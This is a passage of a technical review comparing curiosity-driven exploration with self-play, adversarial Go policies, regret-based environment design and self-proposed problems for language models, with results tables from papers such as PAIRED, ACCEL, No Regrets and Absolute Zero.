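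The AlphaStar researchers used human data to solve the kind of exploration problem that curiosity was supposed to solve. Every agent first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Later training penalised agents for straying too far from that imitation, and sometimes rewarded them for following the opening of a particular human game. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of players, and the researchers describe their use of human data as critical to the final result.

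### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also miss part of a game altogether. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The adversary learned only from its own moves because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

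The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched KataGo.

This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough. These win rates are against KataGo without the repair:

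| Simulations per move by KataGo | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays much better than the best humans at 4,096 simulations. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would beat the adversary. Some researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors cycles to have mostly disappeared at this level of skill. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. People have since used the trick against several other Go programs. A separate group had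 trained adversaries against a replica of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games against the bare network and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to defend against the attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then won almost no games, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

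In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of network used in most Go programs with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries overcame all of these defences.

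| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate | Trick |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Gift of two stones |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Ring |
| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Ring |

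The vision transformer reached a professional level of play but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits has little incentive to explore, and both can converge on a way of judging groups of stones that works in their games but fails badly on rings.

A reward for prediction error would have given an agent a reason to return to the rings after finding them, because KataGo was almost certain of winning when a ring was captured, and the error would have been very high. A reward for novelty would have done little to help the agent find them in the first place. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nearly every position in the middle of a game is new, and rewarding new positions would hardly favour rings over anything else. The adversary found the rings with an extrinsic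 reward for beating a fixed opponent.

The Go results are strong evidence that self-play leaves gaps, but the failed defences make them weak evidence that curiosity would fill those gaps. By the end of the nine rounds, KataGo had seen a great many ring positions and still lost to variants that look almost the same to a human. Informative data was no longer scarce, but the network was failing to generalise from it, so a curiosity reward that only collected more examples might not have fixed the problem.

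### Hide-and-seek

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* and AlphaZero used different environments, so we can't tell from their results which training signal teaches more. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to a direct comparison. They built a simulated playground with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, where teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek.

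The hiders get +1 at each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they get no reward for touching anything. All the agents share one network and play against each other.

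Six stages of strategy followed:

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---:|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
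| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, which the researchers had expected to end the contest, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it to the fort. This worked because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while holding the box it is standing on, though the designers hadn't intended this as a means of transport. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in, instead of building a large fort around the food as the researchers expected.

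Through competition, each team's new strategies gave the other team new problems to solve. But the environment also had to offer enough to do. With one agent per team, no walls and a fixed number of boxes, only two stages appeared. Baker and colleagues think the game as built probably has no seventh stage, so its novelty would run out, as the novelty of the deterministic reactions did in Schmidhuber's 100-state world.

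### Self-play against curiosity rewards

To compare self-play with curiosity, Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the same kind of world on a curiosity reward alone. Their main version was count-based. The program keeps a count $N(S)$ of how often the agent has been in each state $S$ and pays

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

so that the first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

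How well this worked depended on what counted as a state. When the state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and speed, or gave up to three agents everything a hide-and-seek player observes, the boxes moved much less. The program divides each measurement into 30 bins, so two coordinates give 900 possible states and six measurements give 729 million. With so many states, almost any small movement leads to a new one, so the agent does not need to push a box across the room. Random network distillation did only slightly better on the full observations.

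A person therefore had to specify which features of the world were interesting for the curious agent. The hide-and-seek players received the full observations and learned on their own that boxes mattered, because they affected who won. This is the study's best evidence for self-play over curiosity, although the amount of movement is a crude measure of skill.

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills were useful for other tasks. They trained three groups of agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. One group had been pretrained on hide-and-seek, one had been pretrained on the count-based reward, and one had no pretraining.

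| Task | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek pretraining compared |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls, and later report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it, and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
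| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no pretraining, but slower to learn |

In Object Counting, unlike the other four tasks, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small new output layer, so the task tests what the agent's memory already holds rather than how quickly it can learn.

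Three wins out of five is a modest result, and Baker and colleagues say the differences weren't drastic. They ran three trials of each task, except for Construction from Blueprint, which had six. The failure on Shelter Construction is surprising because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills are so entangled with the original game that a new task can reuse the network's learned perception but not its learned skills.

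The researchers found further support for that suspicion when they repeated the five tasks with agents saved at each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so their memory or navigation had improved. On the two building tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had mastered forts and ramps. So whatever hide-and-seek contributed to building mostly didn't come from learning to use tools. Agents were best at counting hidden boxes at the first stage and later lost the ability.

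The comparison is valuable because the agents shared a physics engine, a network design and most training settings, but it can't show that self-play beats curiosity in general. It tested state counts and random network distillation, neither of which measures learning progress. Later curiosity rewards such as BYOL-Explore were better, though BYOL-Explore also struggled with 3D objects without a task reward. The team that made the game also made the test tasks, which used the same boxes and ramps and so may favour agents that had competed over them. The curious agents had no opponents, so the comparison changes both the reward and the presence of other agents. Giving hide-and-seek players a curiosity reward as well would have helped to separate these two effects, but the study didn't include such a group.

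## Training environments chosen by regret

The hide-and-seek players probably ran out of new strategies because their playground offered no more. Unsupervised environment design changes the environment as the learner improves. A teacher builds or picks environments, called levels, and a student learns to act in them. The student's reward comes only from the task, such as reaching the goal in a maze. The teacher usually chooses levels by regret, the gap between the best return possible on a level and the return the student gets. (Return is the total reward from one attempt.)

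### Three ways to choose a maze

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the method "unsupervised environment design" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment with some features unspecified, such as the positions of blocks in a maze, and the teacher chooses them.

The simplest teacher places the blocks at random, which researchers call domain randomization. Random blocks rarely line up into walls, so the student may never see anything like a proper maze. A teacher rewarded for lowering the student's return can wall off the goal, and the student learns nothing from an unsolvable maze. A teacher rewarded for regret gains nothing by doing that, because the best possible return on an unsolvable maze is zero and so is the regret. It also gains nothing from a maze the student has mastered.

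Dennis and colleagues connect the three teachers to older rules for deciding without known probabilities. Random placement corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely. Lowering the student's return corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. Raising the student's regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what was achievable.

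Choosing levels by regret also tends to put easy levels first. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which a student that reaches the goal in $T$ steps gets a reward of $1 - T/250$, and a student that runs out of time gets nothing. If the student fails in two mazes, one with a 25-step solution and one with a 200-step solution, its regret is 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so the teacher chooses the short maze over the long one until the student can solve it.

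### Estimating regret with a second student

The teacher doesn't know the best possible return on a new level. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second student, called the antagonist. The student they actually want to train is the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher sets the open features of the level.
2. Both students attempt the level several times.
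3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If neither student can solve a level, the estimate is zero and the teacher gets no reward. The teacher therefore learns to build levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve the simpler levels, the teacher has to build harder ones.

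Dennis and colleagues tested students in unfamiliar mazes without further training (a zero-shot test), and PAIRED's students did better than those trained by the other two teachers. But PAIRED's teacher is hard to train, because it gets a reward only after making many choices and must then learn which of them mattered. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) brought PAIRED roughly level with later methods, partly by rewarding the teacher and the students for less predictable behaviour.

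### Keeping good levels and editing them

Prioritized level replay, introduced in 2021, uses a program that generates random levels instead of a trained teacher. The student tries each level, and the program scores it by an estimate of regret and stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. In the robust version, the student trains only on levels from the buffer, and its first attempt at a new level is used only to score that level.

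In a common form of the method, the chance of replaying level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{1/\text{rank}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{rank}_j} + \tau\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

where the highest-scoring level has rank 1, $c$ counts the levels replayed so far, $C_i$ is the value of $c$ when level $i$ last came up, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the second term. With four levels in the buffer, the first term alone would give them 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the training. The second term brings back levels that the student hasn't tried for a while, since their scores may be out of date.

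Random search becomes inefficient as the student improves, because fewer random levels are both hard enough to be useful and still solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACCEL, a method that makes small random changes to levels that already scored well. In the maze task, it starts with empty rooms, then adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal. It keeps an edited level only if its estimated regret is high. This assumes that small edits usually change regret only a little, so a level close to a useful one is probably useful too.

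ACCEL borrowed the idea of evolving levels from POET, a 2019 system that generated obstacle courses for two-legged walkers. POET trained a population of agents, each specialized in its own terrain, and kept only courses on which an agent's return fell between 50 and 300, limits that its designers chose by hand. ACCEL replaces those limits with estimated regret and trains a single student to handle every level. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL's courses became about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the training experience.

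They also tested students on unseen mazes designed by people. ACCEL's students solved nearly all of them, while students trained with prioritized level replay solved less than 80%. (Both figures are averages of the middle half of the results.) Cho and colleagues later reran the same methods on twelve mazes and six walking terrains. The table gives the average success rates.

| Method | Mazes, 10,000 updates | Mazes, 20,000 updates | Walking, 10,000 updates | Walking, 20,000 updates |
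|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random levels | 23 | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| Prioritized level replay (robust) | 45 | 65 | 7 | 6 |
| ACCEL | 54 | 60 | 29 | 34 |

In both studies, choosing levels beat taking them at random in mazes. It is less certain that editing beats replay there, since ACCEL fell slightly behind in the longer runs. Cho and colleagues collected about half as much experience per update, which may explain some of the difference. Editing was far better on the walking terrains.

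### What minimax regret guarantees

Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$, a way of choosing actions, can expect on level $\theta$, and let $\pi^*_\theta$ be the best policy for that level. If the teacher and the student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the student's policy solves

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

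The student has then minimized its largest regret across all levels. A student trained to maximize its average return might neglect a few rare levels.

Dennis and colleagues prove a more concrete result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimising the largest regret also produces such a policy. The proof requires the gap between success and failure returns to be larger than the spread of returns within either group. For example, successes could return 0.8 to 1 and failures 0 to 0.1.

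The guarantee applies only at equilibrium, which training may never reach. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the original proof assumes a student choosing from a finite list of policies with fixed responses. Real students and teachers are neural networks that change by small steps and act partly at random, and there is no general proof that two such networks will reach an equilibrium. They may instead cycle through strategies, as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors.

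Training can reach an equilibrium while the student still has more to learn. Suppose the exit is behind the left door in one level and behind the right door in another. The student can't tell the levels apart and gets only one try. The best policy for either level earns 1, but a student that guesses earns 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5 on both and no training can reduce it. A teacher that maximises regret will keep choosing these two levels over one with a regret of 0.4, even if the student could learn that one completely. Monette and colleagues call this regret stagnation, a term from earlier work.

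Their method uses a teacher that learns how often to use each level in a fixed set and gets a bonus for spreading its choices. They prove that a version based on regret approaches a point where neither the teacher nor the student can gain much by small changes. The practical version relaxes some of the proof's assumptions because this works better, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

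### The mazes and the coin

Methods that replay levels have only one student, so they estimate regret from that student's own results. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the student has achieved on the level and subtracts the return it predicts. Another, positive value loss, measures how far results exceed the student's predictions and counts shortfalls as zero.

A newer alternative to estimating regret scores each level by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on the level. The score has a maximum of 0.25, at $p = 0.5$. AlphaStar used the same formula to choose opponents for its struggling agents.

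Suppose a level is decided in a single step, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the student correctly estimates its probability of success, $p$. The reward then exceeds this estimate by $1-p$ with probability $p$, so positive value loss equals the learnability score, $p(1-p)$. The table compares the scores for four mazes and for a level whose reward depends only on a coin flip.

| Level | True regret | Best return minus average return | $p(1-p)$ |
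|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mastered maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable maze, solved 30% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Solvable maze, never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

True regret is highest for a solvable maze that the student has never solved, but the two estimates can't distinguish it from an impossible one. PAIRED can tell them apart only if its antagonist solves the maze. Overlooking such a maze may not matter much at first, because a student that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from.

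The coin flip is a more serious problem. Every policy has an expected return of 0.5, so the true regret is zero. But even after a million flips, the best return the student has seen is 1, which is 0.5 above its average, and the learnability score is still at its maximum. A teacher that follows either score will therefore keep choosing the coin. This is a form of the noisy-TV problem that affects the estimate but not true regret. PAIRED has the same weakness because it also subtracts an average from a best result.

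### What the estimates actually select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual estimates fail even without coins. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates a map with a laser rangefinder. They sorted 2,500 levels by how often a trained robot solved them and compared each level's scores with its learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the robot had mastered often scored as highly as useful ones.

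They then looked at the levels that each method had stored for training. The figures are averages over the whole of training.

| Source of levels | Student's success rate | Learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
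| Levels selected for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The stored levels were hardly more learnable than random ones, and the students had already mastered most of them. The same was true of the 50 highest-scoring levels.

In the one-step example, positive value loss exactly matches learnability if the student estimates its chance of success accurately. The mismatch in JaxNav therefore suggests that the robot's estimates were inaccurate, as Rutherford and colleagues also suspect. The robot senses only part of the map at a time, so it often can't tell whether an attempt is going well.

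Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, tries the current student on thousands of random levels, ranks them by $p(1-p)$ and trains on the highest. In JaxNav with a single robot, all the methods had about the same success rate over random levels, but the new method did better on the levels where each student was weakest. It also did better than the other methods with several robots, on worst-case mazes, and in XLand-Minigrid, a simple grid world. The simulator ran the extra trials in parallel, so they added little time. A run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary ACCEL.

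In another test, the researchers gave the teacher something close to true regret by removing impossible levels and ranking the rest by failure rate. This teacher performed as well as Sampling for Learnability. So regret was a good guide in JaxNav, and the problem was how it had been estimated. When the researchers left the impossible levels in, ranking by failure rate worked badly because those levels came first.

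The exact shape of the learnability score seems to matter less than leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. A score that treated all other levels equally did worse than $p(1-p)$ but still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Rutherford and colleagues note that all of this applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, an assumption that excludes the coin flip.

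### Putting prediction error back

TRACED builds on ACCEL and adds a more familiar signal to the score. A separate network learns to predict the student's next observation from its current one and its action. The estimate of regret becomes

$$\widehat{\text{regret}} = \text{positive value loss} + \alpha \times \text{average prediction error}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Cho and colleagues reason that positive value loss misses the part of regret that comes from misjudging where an action leads. They also raise a level's priority if training on it made other levels easier, a measure they call co-learnability.

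After 10,000 updates, TRACED's students solved 66% of attempts in the twelve mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL's. On the walking terrains, the figures were 36% and 29%. Prioritized level replay did about as well as TRACED in the mazes after twice as many updates. TRACED took about 6% longer to train there than ACCEL. Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 updates because performance went up and down in a longer trial, so it isn't clear whether the advantage lasts.

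It's also hard to say how much of the gain came from prediction error. In one test on the mazes, removing prediction error lowered the solved rate from 70% to 40%, while removing co-learnability lowered it only to 65%. In another test, the researchers set the weight of each term to zero, which should be equivalent, and the solved rate was 60% without prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. Prediction error looks far more important in the first test, but co-learnability looks more important in the second.

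Giving prediction error too much weight was harmful. With $\alpha$ at 100 instead of 1, the solved rate fell to 7%. The maze obeys fixed rules, but the student sees only a small area around itself, so it can't always predict what will come into view next. A teacher that mostly follows prediction error may therefore favour mazes with irregular layouts over mazes that help the student learn to find its way.

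The paper's theoretical argument for the added term has a gap. Cho and colleagues prove that prediction error, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on how much a wrong model of the environment can distort regret, but they then subtract this limit as if it were the actual distortion. On a level with a noisy television, prediction error would stay high even if the model caused no distortion, and adding it would move the estimate further from true regret. They acknowledge that highly random environments could make the signal noisy.

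### A language model as the teacher

Adding blocks to a maze makes it harder but can't turn it into a different kind of task. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model writes levels as short Python programs. The student plays Craftax, a survival game in which it must gather materials, make tools and fight its way down through a series of floors. Each program can change the landscape, the student's starting equipment, the strength of enemies and the goal.

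Each new level starts from an old level that the student solves at least half the time and from which every level already derived still defeats the student. The language model reads a description of the old level and a record of what the student can do, describes a suitable next level, and writes its code. A short trial run removes programs that crash. The student also spends 20% of its training on the ordinary game.

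One early level provided workstations and materials, and the student's goal was to make iron armour. Once the student could do this, the language model wrote a version with no workstations and an extra goal. Later levels had more enemies, and eventually one required the student to go down to the second floor.

After two billion steps, students trained this way averaged a return of 48.55 in ordinary Craftax, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games, while students trained by other methods never did.

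The best alternative was the same student with no curriculum at all. Prioritized level replay and Sampling for Learnability brought no benefit in Craftax. Those methods could choose only among random landscapes, and a different landscape doesn't make it any easier to learn to fight gnomes. (Sampling for Learnability also had fewer training updates, because its trial runs used up part of the two billion steps.)

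Further tests by Mitsides and colleagues support this explanation:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Old level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion weights instead of 235 billion) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion weights) | 44.38 |
| Language model can set only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model has no information about the student or the old level | 41.12 |

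The method lost most of its advantage when the language model couldn't change the starting conditions or the rules, and all of it when the language model had no information about the student's progress. The comparison counts steps in the game but not the language model's computation, so it doesn't show which method uses the least computation overall.

Mitsides and colleagues used $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, to choose which levels to build on and which to replay. They recognise that a level decided by luck will keep scoring high enough to be selected. They suggest adding a measure of learning progress based on how quickly $p$ is changing, which would be zero for a coin flip.

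### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind applied the same principle on a much larger scale in XLand, a 3D world where a program generates the terrain, objects and goals of each game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the first version. Before using a task for training, the program compared the agent's results with those of a simple control policy. It kept tasks on which the agent rarely scored highly but tended to do better than the control policy. Each final agent trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. Parker-Holder and colleagues count XLand among the well-known successes in which an adaptive curriculum played a key role.

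DeepMind's Adaptive Agent followed in 2023, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. In this version of XLand, objects can combine to make new ones, and the rules for combining them change from task to task. The agent gets several attempts at each task and learns from them through its memory while its weights stay fixed. On new tasks, it typically worked out the rules and found a good solution within minutes, about as fast as people did.

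The researchers tried two ways of selecting the Adaptive Agent's training tasks. One filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard, and tasks where an agent that did nothing got the same result. The other, prioritized level replay, used an estimate of regret to choose tasks. Both worked better than choosing tasks at random.

The Adaptive Agent explored without a curiosity reward because exploring helped it score. If it discovered on the first attempt that combining two objects makes a third, it could use that on the next. Unlike the agents trained on curiosity alone, it also handled a wide range of tasks with a single network, though all of them took place in the same kind of world.

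### Replaced, or moved to the teacher?

There is a good case that regret replaces curiosity. Regret depends on the task's reward, so it is an extrinsic signal. It is zero on a level full of unfamiliar sights if the student already reaches the exit as fast as possible. The teacher finds informative levels and puts them in a workable order, two of the things researchers had used curiosity to do. A good order also reduces how much the student has to explore. ACCEL starts with empty rooms, where random moves soon reach the goal, and then adds blocks a few at a time.

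The case that curiosity has moved to the teacher depends on what the programs compute. Nobody can calculate true regret in complex environments, and one substitute, positive value loss, comes from the student's errors in predicting its own return. A teacher that maximises it favours levels where the student's return is higher than it predicted. TRACED adds an ordinary prediction-error term, but uses it to guide the teacher's choice of levels instead of the student's choice of actions. Mitsides and colleagues suggest learning progress as a remedy, which is the measure Schmidhuber proposed for the same problem in 1991.

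Most of these systems are better described as moving the curiosity drive from the student to the teacher than as replacing it. But positive value loss and $p(1-p)$ concern only the student's success at the task, which is much narrower than surprise about the world. They give a teacher no reward for choosing a level that would teach the student something interesting but irrelevant to its score.

People still partly supply the new problems, because they decide what the teacher can vary. In the maze studies, the teacher can place up to about 60 blocks on a small grid and choose where the goal goes, but it can't add a locked door and a key, however much regret it is trying to produce. The walking terrains have eight adjustable features, such as the height of stairs and the width of gaps. People also wrote XLand's generator and the rewards for all these tasks. The language model in Craftax has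 far more freedom, but Mitsides and colleagues point out that it can't invent mechanics that the game's engine doesn't support.

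## Language models that set their own problems

In Craftax, a language model wrote levels for another learner, but a language model can also write problems for itself if something can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on small programming puzzles that the models had written themselves. The models' scores on programming and mathematics tests rose, although this stage of training used no collection of human problems. Unlike AlphaZero's training, the method also rewards a model for choosing problems that it finds difficult.

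### One round of Absolute Zero

One language model plays two roles. As the proposer it writes problems, as the solver it answers them, and a single set of weights learns from both. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list turns [1, 2, 3, 4] into 20. There are three kinds of problem:

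- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Here [2, 4] would also be correct, because it gives 20 too.
- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests the program on further examples.

A round of deduction goes as follows:

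1. The training software shows the model some of its own earlier problems and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The software rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes the official answer.
3. The model, now as solver, predicts the output several times.
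4. Python checks the predictions. A correct one earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver was right.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the outputs that earned reward, in both roles.

Zhao and colleagues supplied one example to start the process, a program that returns whatever it receives.

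Running each program twice guards against the noisy-TV problem, since the proposer could otherwise earn reward for difficulty by writing programs that flip a coin. But two runs of a program that rolls a die agree one time in six, so some random programs will pass this check. A deterministic program can also scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is 0 or 1. Such programs pass every check, and the solver could practise on them indefinitely without learning anything.

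### How hard the problems should be

Let $p$ be the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. The proposer's reward for a valid problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5. That seems to favour extremely hard problems, although Zhao and colleagues say they want moderate difficulty. In practice, the solver usually fails every attempt at an extremely hard problem, and the proposer then gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the average reward is

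$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-q) - (1-q)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when $q$ is about 26%. With 16 attempts, the peak moves to about 17%, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the problems become.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two separate copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions in ordinary language and a Solver that answers them. Nothing outside the two models checks the answers. Instead, the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If $s$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

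$$r_{\text{challenge}} = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

This reward peaks when half of the attempts agree. It resembles the learnability score $p(1-p)$ but measures agreement rather than success, so a question earns the full reward when half of the attempts give the same wrong answer.

| Success or agreement rate | Absolute Zero, observed rate | Absolute Zero, average over eight attempts | R-Zero |
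|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on nine human-written benchmarks, three in programming and six in mathematics. Each score below is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average, in percent.

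| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The trained Coder 7B beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, though that model was trained on 57,000 human-collected problems. With Llama, training on human-collected problems worked slightly better (20.5).

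The most surprising gain is in mathematics, where the Coder 7B's average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on Python. Some of this gain probably came from better use of knowledge already in the model. The 14B Coder started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B, which is odd for a larger model of the same family. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B finished at 46.8, while the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 46.7 without this training.

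Rewarding the proposer accounts for 1.4 points of a 7-point gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5 7B scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. Showing the proposer its own earlier problems helped more, since the score fell to 43.8 without them. In line with these results, *Reproducing Absolute Zero*, a small independent replication, reports that the solver's accuracy on unseen problems rose by about ten percentage points over 200 epochs, while the proposer's reward stayed low until step 180.

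Training the problem-writer, called the Challenger, mattered more in *R-Zero*. According to the project page, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 42.6 on mathematics before training. Questions from an untrained Challenger raised this to 44.4, while one round with a trained Challenger raised it to 48.1 and three rounds raised it to 49.1.

Selecting problems well may be enough, without training the model that writes them. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a frozen model to write problems and vary them, then selects which to keep based on the solver's results. It did about as well as R-Zero in less than half the training time.

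### Curiosity in the problem-writer

The deduction task in Zhao and colleagues' system is very close to Schmidhuber's 1991 pairing of a controller with a world model. The proposer acts as the controller when it chooses a program and an input, and the solver acts as the world model when it predicts what Python will return. The proposer's reward, which Zhao and colleagues call a "learnability reward", is the solver's error rate, except that the proposer gets no reward for problems the solver always fails. This exception and the exclusion of random programs deal with known weaknesses of prediction-error reward.

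The proposer's reward is a curiosity reward, though it isn't called one. It can count as coming from the learner's own state even though Python marks the answers, because Schmidhuber's controller also needed the environment to reveal what happened before an error could be computed. The reward also serves no outside task, since nobody wants these programs for anything. The solver's reward is not a curiosity reward, because it is given for correct answers. Amayuelas and colleagues require a curious agent to act in order to learn, and the proposer comes closer to this than the island agents do.

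This reward is a crude form of curiosity, though. Zhao and colleagues say it captures how much the model should improve by practising a problem, but the formula measures only the problem's difficulty at a single moment, not whether practice helped. The scrambling program from earlier would keep earning about 0.5, whereas a reward for learning progress would soon fall to zero.

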